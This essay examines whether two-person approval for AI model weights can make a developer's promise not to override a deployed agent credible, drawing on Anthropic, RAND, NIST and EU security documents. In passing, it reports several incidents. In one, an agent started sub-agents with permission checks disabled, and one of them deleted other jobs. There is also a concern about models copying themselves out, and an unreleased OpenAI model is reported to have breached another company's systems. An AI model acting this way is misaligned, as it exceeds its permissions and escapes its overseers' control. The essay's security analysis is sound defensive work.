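# Multi-party authorization for AI model weights, and whether it can back a promise not to override a deployed agent

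## Overrides, model weights and credible promises

Multi-party authorization is a security rule that allows a sensitive action only if two or more people approve it. A bank vault that opens only when two people turn their keys is a familiar example. Some developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) apply the rule to their model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. They adopted it to stop thieves and rogue employees.

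Multi-party authorization may also help a company make credible promises about its AI agents. Agents have begun to make agreements on behalf of people, and anyone who relies on such an agreement depends on the company behind the agent as well as on the agent. The company can rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the underlying model or cancel what the agent agreed to. It can promise not to, but such a promise is easy to make, so the other side wants a reason to believe it. A rule that stops any one employee from accessing or changing the model alone might provide one.

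### What a developer can change

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, explains that training on many examples gives the weights their values. Further training on new data, called fine-tuning, changes those values and usually takes far less money and computing power than building a model from scratch. Someone who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

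Some developers publish their model weights. Others keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send inputs and receive outputs through an interface. Customers of these closed models do not have the weights, so they cannot check directly whether the weights used on Tuesday are the same as those used on Monday.

Developers guard model weights closely because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that a thief with the weights could run such a model for half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND's analysis covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and leaves out protecting the model's integrity against tampering. Someone who relies on an agent's word faces a different risk, which is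 that the model's rightful owner will alter it.

Weights alone do not make an agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and its own use of tools, and lists four components. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates them with an agent that files receipts from a business trip:

- The model reads the receipts and plans the work.
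- The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, for example to flag any charge over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation.
- Tools connect the model to email, a calendar or the expense software. Without them it could read a receipt but could not file it.
- The environment is the product in which the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems within its reach.

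The agent's behaviour depends on all four. A developer that wanted this agent to stop filing claims could retrain the model, but adding a line to the instructions or withdrawing the permission to use the expense software would be much quicker.

Developers can also adjust filters separately from the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that have Claude Opus 4.8 answer queries on some topics in Fable's place; they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The later pair described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Moving a customer from one to the other changes what the customer can do without changing the underlying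 model.

An override is any act by the developer that changes, replaces, stops or countermands a deployed agent, whichever layer it touches. The definition is deliberately wide and covers both routine maintenance and urgent repair. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an urgent repair at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out an update to its GPT‑4o model on Friday, April 25, 2025, and found by Sunday that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Both acts were overrides, but only the second changed the weights, by replacing them with an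 older set that needed no new training.

Both were overrides, and OpenAI had good reason for both. A promise never to override anything would have left users with the faulty model. Someone doing business with an agent cares about a narrower promise, that the developer will not step in to escape an agreement the agent has made.

### Who relies on the agent

A counterparty is a person, firm or other agent that relies on a deployed agent's word. Such counterparties already exist on a small scale. In December 2025 Anthropic set up a classified-ads market for 69 of its employees, each represented by a Claude agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents closed deals without going back to their humans for approval, and the employees later met to hand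 over the goods.

The experiment happens to isolate the counterparty's problem, which is that an agent cannot guarantee that the company running the market will honour a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one, which it identified after the participants had filled in a survey. The participants were volunteers, and the extra markets existed for research. Agents closed deals in all four, but nothing they wrote could determine whether Anthropic would honour them. Anthropic adds that the legal and policy frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist, so a counterparty cannot be sure what a court would do if a deal fell through.

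### Why a sincere promise may fail

Courts matter here because the right to be sued is the power to make a promise, as the economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Textbooks list this "right" among the privileges of a corporation. Without it, nobody would lend to a firm or sign a contract with it, because nobody could hold it to its word. Schelling argued that people need the same power whenever an agreement leaves either side an incentive to cheat. He gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear silence in return, and both would be better off, but neither can find a way to make the oath binding.

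A promise is credible if the counterparty has reason to expect it will be kept even when breaking it would benefit the promisor. Good intentions are not enough, because the promisor's incentives change once the counterparty has acted on the promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977) analyzed this problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Economists call it time inconsistency, because the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to take it.

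In their flood plain example, a government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it could discourage building by declaring that it will never pay for dams and levees. Once the houses are up, though, protecting them is the better policy, even at some cost. People expect this, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but a government that always did so would leave inventors with little incentive to invent.

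Kydland and Prescott formalize the point in a two-period model. What people do in the first period depends partly on the policy they expect in the second. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose the best available action treats those earlier decisions as fixed, and so ignores the expected policy's effect on them. Choosing the best action at each step therefore gives the best overall result only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare. They note that the policymaker is not short-sighted. He may weigh the entire future correctly at every step and still end up with a worse outcome, because nothing makes him consider later what people expected of him earlier. A patient and well-meaning AI developer could have the same problem.

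Reputation gives a developer some reason to keep its promise, because a developer that deals with thousands of counterparties has a good deal to lose by cheating one of them. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side values the future business that cheating would destroy. This restraint weakens as the gain from a single breach grows. Schelling also noted that reputation is no use as a pledge if outsiders cannot observe whether a party kept its word. An override can be hard to observe. When an order placed by an agent falls through, the counterparty may not know whether the developer intervened or the agent changed course by itself.

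### When the counterparty should accept

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much credibility is enough. Suppose a developer runs an agent that buys its supplies, and the agent offers a workshop an order for custom brackets. The workshop, as the counterparty, must cut the metal before it is paid. It gains 4 if the developer honours the agreement, loses 6 in labour and scrap if the developer overrides the agent and cancels, and gets 0 if it refuses the order.

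Let *p* be the chance, as the workshop judges it, that the developer will override the agreement. The workshop's expected gain from accepting is

4 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 4 − 10*p*

This is above zero only when *p* is below 0.4. At a 10% chance of an override, the order is worth 3 on average and the workshop should take it, but at 50% it is worth −1 and the workshop should refuse. In general, the break-even chance is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4, so a counterparty with more to lose needs a more reliable promise. If the workshop stood to lose 16, the break-even chance would be 0.2.

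The arithmetic assumes that the workshop cares only about its average result. A small firm would set a stricter limit if one cancelled order could ruin it. Only overrides that defeat the agreement count toward *p*, so a change to the agent's tone of voice is excluded.

The developer in the example faces a time-inconsistency problem. Suppose it earns something if the deal goes through, more if it can cancel after the market price of brackets drops, and nothing if the workshop refuses the order. Suppose too that the price drops half the time. A workshop that expects the developer to cancel whenever that is profitable will put *p* at 0.5 and refuse, so the developer will earn nothing. The developer would do better to give up its freedom to cancel, provided the workshop could see that it had.

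A control that a developer offers as reassurance wins the order only if it lowers *p*, the workshop's estimate of the chance of an override, far enough for the workshop to accept. Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.5 is a large improvement, but the workshop still refuses, whereas a smaller reduction from 0.5 to 0.3 wins the order. Because *p* is the workshop's own estimate, a developer that would almost never override can still lose the order if it cannot show this.

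### Two keys and a time lock

Schelling's remedy was commitment, a voluntary and irreversible surrender of one's freedom of choice. He imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who has seen the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

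Schelling himself pointed out weaknesses in the arrangement. It has no effect unless the seller can see and understand it. The seller might also find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released, though the buyer could make this more expensive by betting with several people. A promise differs from this kind of commitment because it is made to the counterparty, who may fairly release the developer from it. The workshop is concerned with a release granted by someone else.

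Multi-party authorization clearly restricts someone's freedom of choice, but it is hard to say whose. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends two-party control, the version with two people, for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and compares it to a vault with two keys. Nobody has standing access to the critical systems, so an employee who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and use it within a limited time. The stated purpose is to protect the models from theft and misuse, including by insiders.

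Two-party control as Anthropic describes it works like a bank vault with two keys. The keys protect the bank from a dishonest clerk but do little to restrain the bank itself, because a manager who wants the vault open can tell both keyholders to open it, and they have strong reason to obey. Similarly, if a developer's management decides to cancel the workshop's order, the employee who asks for access and the coworker who approves it both work for that management. Schelling mentions a different device, the time lock, which keeps a vault shut until a set hour. A robber gains nothing by threatening the manager, because the manager cannot open the door either.

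A company's internal rules can sometimes bind it. Another of Schelling's house buyers is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. The limit is purely internal, yet it holds against the seller if the directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot exceed his authority, and the seller knows all this. If any of these conditions is missing, the limit becomes a bargaining position that the buyer may abandon. An approval rule for model weights would have to meet similar conditions before the workshop could lower its estimate of *p* because of it. The question is whether a rule that protects a company from its own members can also bind the company.

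## Following a request for weight access from start to approval

Anthropic has publicly described its approval rule for model weights several times since July 2023, in enough detail to trace a request from start to approval. The fullest account is *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of safeguards for models that might help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some of the safeguards block dangerous answers, and others, including the approval rule, protect the weights, because a thief could run the model on his own machines without Anthropic's filters and monitoring. Anthropic first applied the full set to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

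### From no access to temporary access

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has to work on the weights directly to find out why a model fails on one type of server. Under the rule she starts with no access, and then goes through these steps:

1. She requests access and proves her identity with a physical security key, a small device that she must have with her.
2. She gives a justification.
3. A second person authorises the request. This has to happen at the time of the request, so an approval from last month is no use to her.
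4. The system opens access for a limited period.
5. Access ends automatically when the period runs out.

Software runs the procedure and ends access automatically, so nobody has to remember to do either. Companies often grant permissions for a good reason and then forget about them, and every forgotten permission makes one more account worth stealing. With time-limited access, if an engineer needed the weights in March and has since moved to other work, a thief who stole their account in June would have to make a new request to get the weights.

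Anthropic's description omits details that a counterparty would want, including how long access lasts, how the second person is chosen, and whether the approver reads the commands that the engineer plans to run or only her reason for running them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the approver only as a second employee, and Anthropic notes in a footnote that it removed some content there for public safety. Keeping such details from potential thieves is sensible, but the workshop from the earlier example cannot see them either.

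### What a thief can do with one account

Anthropic says the approval step is meant to make it less likely that a single compromised user account will expose the weights. The step is one of ten controls that Anthropic lists in the February report, and a thief would run into most of the others before or after it.

The table shows what eight of the ten controls do to a criminal who has got hold of the engineer's password or copied the token that keeps her logged in. The last column shows what the same control does if the engineer herself wants to misuse the weights. The entries in that column are inferences from how the controls work.

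| Control | Effect on a thief with one stolen account | Effect on the account's real owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | The password alone does not log him in, and a fake login page cannot capture a usable response from the key | None, because she holds the key |
| Approved devices | He cannot log in from his own computer | None, because she has an approved laptop |
| Approved network locations | The copied token fails when he uses it from elsewhere | None while she is at work |
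| Hourly re-authentication | A stolen session on a privileged cloud account is good for an hour at most | She logs in again |
| Second person's approval | He must get a colleague to approve his request | She must get a colleague to approve her request |
| Storage restrictions | He cannot save the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter | The same |
| Limits on outbound data | Copying the weights out is slow and conspicuous | The same |
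| Central logging with automatic alerts | Unusual activity raises an alarm | The same, though her normal work gives her some cover |

The other two controls operate outside the request process. Employee laptops run only pre-approved software, which makes the engineer's machine harder to infect, and barriers between parts of the network keep an intruder in a less sensitive system from reaching a more sensitive one.

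Half of the controls in the table work by distinguishing a thief from the engineer. They do this well, but they don't help if the engineer is the thief. In that case, only the approver can stop her from getting the weights. The remaining controls limit what she can take or make it more likely that someone notices.

Anthropic considered limits on outbound data the most unusual and experimental of its new measures. They protect a model by making its weights, which are very large, slow to copy out. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (an invented figure, though Anthropic does speak of multi-terabyte weights). Over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, a thief could copy them in 27 minutes. If the secure environment lets out no more than 10 megabytes a second, the copy takes 2.3 days, and at 1 megabyte a second it takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice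 a steady stream of data and cut it off. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected eventually to make them low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would have great difficulty getting the weights out before someone noticed.

These limits would not catch an override. A developer that retrains its agent or swaps in an older version moves the weights only within its own perimeter, so no unusual traffic leaves. The storage restrictions don't help for the same reason. Of the measures that could stop or expose the engineer if she tried to steal the weights, only the approval and the logs would still apply if she tried to change the model instead.

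Anthropic points out that the approval step also makes the logs easier to use. Because every session should follow an approved request, one that doesn't is suspicious in itself. Without that requirement, if a few dozen people could open the weights whenever they liked, an intruder's session would look much like everyone else's.

Logs help only if they cover the activity in question. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's security-focused reading of the company's second risk report, describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task there. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The incident was discovered only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant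 to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The blogger does not connect the incident with weight access, but it shows a limit of approving people, since an employee with legitimate access may hand work to software that nobody has separately approved.

### The slow retreat of standing access

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended that the whole industry adopt a rule against standing access, which the company itself was still implementing at the time. Anthropic said the practice was already common in large technology companies and feasible for small AI labs.

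By May 2025 Anthropic was describing a working system of two-party control, but the ASL-3 report describes it only for access to the weights, not for every system that the 2023 recommendation covered. Some changes to code also need extra review, under a separate procedure. In February 2026 Anthropic said the control covered model weights "and other sensitive resources", without naming those resources. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists two-party approval for weight access among ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the approval step has a published caveat, a secret one or none.

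Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from August 31, gives a better idea of how far practice had lagged behind the design. It lists the results of a security drive that began in early April, including a cut in the number of employee and automated accounts that can reach weights or customer data at any time without a new request. Nearly three years after the 2023 post, Anthropic still had such accounts to remove, and it describes reducing their number rather than eliminating them. It gives no count from before or after. Some of the accounts may have reached only customer data, but Anthropic's May 2025 security policy also allows for insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, so it seems unlikely that all of them were limited to customer data.

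The automated accounts may be harder to remove than the human ones. When a server running a customer-facing model restarts overnight, some program must be able to fetch the weights without waiting for two people to approve a request. Standing access for that program is reasonable. But anyone who controls the program, or the instructions it follows, may be able to reach the weights or decide which weights it loads without making a request. How much the approval step covers depends on how many of these accounts remain and who can control them.

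Anthropic says it began the drive because its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that its approach to access and monitoring had not anticipated. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams paused most new features. The drive also went further than the bandwidth limits of 2025. Computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services check each other's identity before they communicate. These substantial changes make theft harder, but none of them restricts Anthropic's own freedom to change a model, which was not the drive's aim.

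### The employees whom the standard leaves out

Anthropic's security standard promises less about the people who use the approval step than one might expect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it names the attackers that count. Criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and internal employees are all on the list. A footnote then divides the employees in two:

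- Basic insider risk comes from an insider who has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- Sophisticated insider risk comes from an insider who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access.

Anthropic undertakes to put robust controls on basic insiders. It places sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with insiders whom a state has compromised.

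The word "sophisticated" is misleading, since the definition depends on whether an insider can request access, regardless of skill. A new engineer who has never broken into anything is a sophisticated insider if he can request access, and anyone who can't is a basic insider, even an expert hacker.

The standard therefore contains no promise that the approval step will stop a dishonest employee, whether a basic or a sophisticated insider. The approval step applies to people who request access to the weights. Anyone who can make such a request is by definition a sophisticated insider, and the standard does not require Anthropic to be highly protected against sophisticated insiders. The system should block basic insiders when they try to make a request, so they never reach the approver.

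Stolen accounts remain in scope. If a criminal gang takes over the engineer's login, the standard still requires Anthropic to keep the gang out. As far as the formal commitment goes, the approver's job is to notice that the person asking is not really the engineer. Anthropic does not claim to have beaten out-of-scope threats, though it doesn't necessarily ignore them, and a second person will surely deter or catch some dishonest colleagues. But a counterparty relying on the standard cannot count on that protection against insiders.

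Anthropic added the exclusion in Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections. The day after the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). Anthropic had called the change minor. Greenblatt doubted this because nobody outside the company knew what share of the staff could get access to "systems that process model weights", and he guessed that it could be high. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against organised crime while excluding these insiders, since criminals typically get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

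Two-party control answers that last objection, but only if the approver checks requests properly. A gang with the engineer's account can make requests as her but still needs her colleague's approval, so protection against the gang does not require complete protection against the engineer. If the gang writes a plausible justification from her account, though, a colleague in a hurry will not be able to tell that she didn't write it.

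Greenblatt argued that a company can learn its security is weak from employees who know the systems, because they can work out how they would steal the weights and complain if it would be too easy. Once the policy is no longer meant to stop these employees, the fact that they could easily steal the weights is no longer evidence that the company has broken its word.

In November 2025, Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the definition could not excuse Anthropic from guarding against the cloud companies that host its models. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the ASL-3 protections extend to every cloud environment, and later said the May 14 update answered Habryka's concerns. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, read "insider" broadly enough to include people at partner companies. Habryka found this reading strange. He estimated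 that it would count some 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, whereas he and others he had asked had imagined 50 to 100.

Karnofsky did not accept that so many people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. But he admitted that he had assumed a sophisticated insider was someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the policy refers to systems that process them. He said he would push for clearer text in the next version. A counterparty has little hope of working out who counts as a sophisticated insider if a senior member of the company cannot.

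The next documents did not settle the question. In February 2026 Anthropic repeated the 2025 definition almost word for word in a footnote. One page earlier, the same report excludes from the standard "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to the relevant systems, and does not mention people who can only request access. The standard now covers the engineer with no standing access if the words after "or" explain "sophisticated insiders", but still excludes her if they add a further group.

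Anthropic says frankly in the February report that it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers because defending against them takes more investment in security than it has made so far. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, both groups were still out of scope in August, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher bar. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the same report, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3". He was concerned about a different threat, a model that copies itself out of the company, and he was not convinced by the report that Anthropic could reliably prevent that.

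### How much the second person adds

A rough calculation shows what the approver contributes in each case. Let *s* be the chance that an outsider gains control of an eligible employee's account during a year, and *b* the chance that a colleague approves a bad request. Without an approval step, the outsider reaches the weights with probability *s*. With it, the probability falls to *s* × *b*. If *s* is 1% and *b* is 10%, the step cuts the yearly risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. (This assumes that the thief cannot take over the approver's account as well, and it leaves out all the other controls.)

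A dishonest engineer already has the account, so *s* drops out. Her chance of success is *b*, or 10% for each attempt, and depends on how carefully her colleagues check requests. It rises to 100% if the approver is in on the plan.

Anthropic gives no figure for *b* in its descriptions of the control, but it reports some discouraging evidence about a similar task. Before its coding agent runs a command that is not on an employee's approved list, the employee usually has to review it. These reviews appear to be weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the job. Anthropic suspects that people grow careless because almost every command they see is harmless. Requests for model weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so approvers will probably review them more carefully. But approvers could also grow careless, since nearly every request will come from an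 honest colleague.

When management has ordered the override, however, *b* is close to 100% even if the approver is alert and honest. The engineer asks for access to the weights and truthfully explains that the company has decided to replace the agent's model, which is the kind of business reason the procedure requires. The approver has to judge whether the request is genuine, but the published procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether granting it would break a promise to someone outside the company. At most, the workshop gains a record with a justification and two names, which an investigator might one day ask to see.

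The workshop in the earlier example put the chance of an override at 0.5, above its break-even point of 0.4. Suppose it adds 0.01 for the chance that a single employee sabotages the agent by tampering with its weights. A perfect approval step would remove that 0.01 but leave the 0.5 unchanged, so the workshop would still refuse the order.

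## Checking what standards and developers require

Anthropic wrote its approval rule for itself, so a published standard might give a counterparty firmer assurance, especially if a regulator enforces it. Several standards cover access to model weights or approval by two people, but none currently requires an AI developer to get a second person's consent before overriding a deployed agent. Some of their wording could still help a developer that wanted to bind itself.

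### Which documents bind a developer

RAND sorts AI systems into five security levels according to the attackers they can probably stop. Level 1 stops amateurs and level 2 stops opportunistic attackers. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 might stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. Multi-party authorization first appears at level 3, which is also the first level meant to stop insiders, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2.

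The levels are recommendations, and RAND warns that they are not a standard. They are a tool for judging how much protection a set of measures is likely to give. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. This was her impression, since developers had not published their levels.

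Lisa Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn level 5 into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, describes it as a project within a US non-profit, so it cannot regulate anyone. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1, in March 2026. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement. The draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

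The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a much broader catalogue of security measures for organisations of all kinds, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to NIST's 2017 draft of the current revision, *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5*, private organisations may use the catalogue voluntarily. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of additions to the catalogue.

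The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most closely tied to a legal duty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but they must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, the Code's security terms apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These terms, in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), also let a signatory replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

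### Which actions need a second person

Suppose a developer's management tells an engineer to stop the agent from honouring the workshop's order. She might replace the model with a different version, retrain it, or edit the software and instructions around it.

RAND is strictest about copying. At level 3, several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy of the full weights, for example when the developer sets up a new data centre or duplicates a model in service. Replacing the agent's model would probably mean copying the new weights to the machines that run it, so the engineer might need these approvals. But the approvals are meant to track copies and prevent theft, so the approvers, like Anthropic's, would have no duty to ask about the workshop.

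RAND wants at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, most obviously the software that controls access to the weights. The agent's instructions and its permission to use the purchasing system would not normally count as sensitive code, so the easiest ways to override the agent might not need a second person's approval.

Retraining is a more awkward case. RAND suggests an interface that would let a researcher fine-tune a model without reading its weights. She sends in data, receives the output of the model's last layer, and returns numbers that specify how the output should change. The system then adjusts the weights. This keeps her from stealing the model but still lets her change how it behaves. RAND calls for security staff to review sensitive actions in advance, which include any access to the weights beyond running the model, but it doesn't specify how many reviewers are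 needed.

RAND's Level 4 adds a recommended delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the code controlling access to the weights, so that several people can see the change and block it. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' devices could propose and approve a change overnight. This is a little like Schelling's time lock, except that management can start the delay whenever it likes and then wait a day.

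Thiergart and colleagues come closer to covering every change to the weights. Their draft calls for dual authorization (two-person approval) for privileged operations that each organisation defines for itself. It emphasises "covered models", the models a developer has decided need level 5 protection, and the cryptographic keys that protect them. A developer could enforce the rule by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone, or by using software that waits for both approvals.

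The weights of covered models stay in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, which are sealed-off networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Any work that needs the weights directly, including training, fine-tuning and running the model, takes place in an enclave. Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, and nobody can write and test code there. An engineer acting alone would find it very hard to retrain a model under these conditions.

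The agent that deals with the workshop could not run on the level 5 network, because it has to send orders to other companies and that network has no external connections. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models are worth more for that research than for serving customers. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer at level 5 could keep running models for users at all. An agent with outside customers would have to run elsewhere, under whatever rules the developer applied there.

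### NIST's blank spaces

NIST's catalogue is easier to adapt to a promise because it lets each organisation decide which actions need two people. The main entry on dual authorization, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, tells an organisation to enforce it for "privileged commands and/or other actions" of its own choosing. Other entries apply the same idea to particular kinds of action:

- implementing changes to chosen system components and system-level information, in the wording given by Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*
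- moving or deleting audit records, in the wording given by Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION*
- deleting or destroying backups, and wiping storage media, both of which NIST lists separately

The entry on system changes is the most directly relevant to overrides. A developer could use it to require two people for a change to the agent's instructions, tools or model. The entries on records and backups would matter after an override. If one employee could erase the audit records, the workshop might never learn who cancelled its order. If she could also delete the backups, the developer might not be able to restore the earlier agent.

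A developer could fill in the blanks with the actions that worry the workshop, including cancelling an agreement, or with only creating new administrator accounts. Either way, it could truthfully say that it uses NIST's control, so the workshop would need to see the completed list.

A related NIST publication on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information calls for dual authorization of "critical or sensitive" operations affecting that information, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. This leaves a similar gap, because someone still has to decide which operations are critical or sensitive.

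### The EU's lighter requirement

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* does not require a second approver. Signatories must explicitly authorise the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the authorisations at least every six months. Weights count as unreleased if the public can't download them, so the rules cover a closed model that already serves customers. Signatories must also limit how many people can reach the weights without using a hardened interface, but the Code doesn't set a number.

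An engineer on the authorised list could therefore open the weights every day for six months without asking anyone, and her employer could still meet this part of the Code. Anthropic's procedure is stricter because it requires a new request and a second person each time.

The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But a counterparty may want an agent to stay on the same model for years. Public models will eventually overtake it, and the Code's security terms will no longer apply.

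The Code's third draft may have been more demanding. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based on that draft. The framework called for security at RAND's level 3 or higher, which would have included multi-party authorization. METR (2025) follows the final Code and instead calls for robust measures designed to protect against threat actors. The final Code cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer might compare itself with.

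### How many people, and who they are

An approval rule is easier to enforce when few people have access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed on how far to limit access. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless far fewer people have authorised access, for instance in the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The disagreement is largely about productivity. Researchers use the weights to find faults and study how a model works, and much of their existing software gives them full access. RAND therefore recommends restricted interfaces, so that fewer people need the weights themselves. At level 3 it proposes these limits:

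- 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
- 20 people may copy the weights.

A dishonest engineer needs only one careless approver, so a smaller group of eligible people gives her fewer chances to find one. In a group of 20 she can approach 19 colleagues, compared with 99 in a group of 100.

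Thiergart and colleagues give more detail about who the approvers should be. They divide a developer's jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary staff to custodians of the weights. At least one custodian must take part in any dual authorization of an operation on the weights. Custodians undergo interviews and background checks, are screened again every 13 months, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorization particularly important because a private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. These measures are meant to find spies and unreliable employees, but a reliable custodian would probably still follow management's orders.

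RAND comes closer to requiring an approver who can refuse the boss. At level 4, the security team has a veto, "formally and in practice", over decisions about products and networks that may undermine security, even commercially important ones. Employees also have instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved, so RAND allows for the possibility that management is the problem. But the veto covers only decisions that may undermine security, and cancelling the workshop's order would not do that.

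### What the developers publish

Anthropic has stated since May 2025 that access to model weights requires a second person. OpenAI published a comparable document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements, including the EU's Code and a California law on frontier AI.

Blockport's summary of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, lists security measures that include encryption of unreleased weights and "multi-party approval for sensitive actions." Blockport does not specify which actions are sensitive or who approves them. It also presents the measures as advice from OpenAI, whereas OpenAI describes the framework as an account of its own practices. A counterparty could not tell from this summary whether replacing a deployed agent's model requires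 anyone's approval.

OpenAI's older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has a different kind of approval process. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deploying powerful models, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. An order to override an agent would probably also come from leadership.

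AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework's security appendix for consisting mostly of principles, such as giving people no more access than they need. Such principles make it hard for an outsider to judge how secure the company is. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A counterparty should therefore check the date of the version it relies on.

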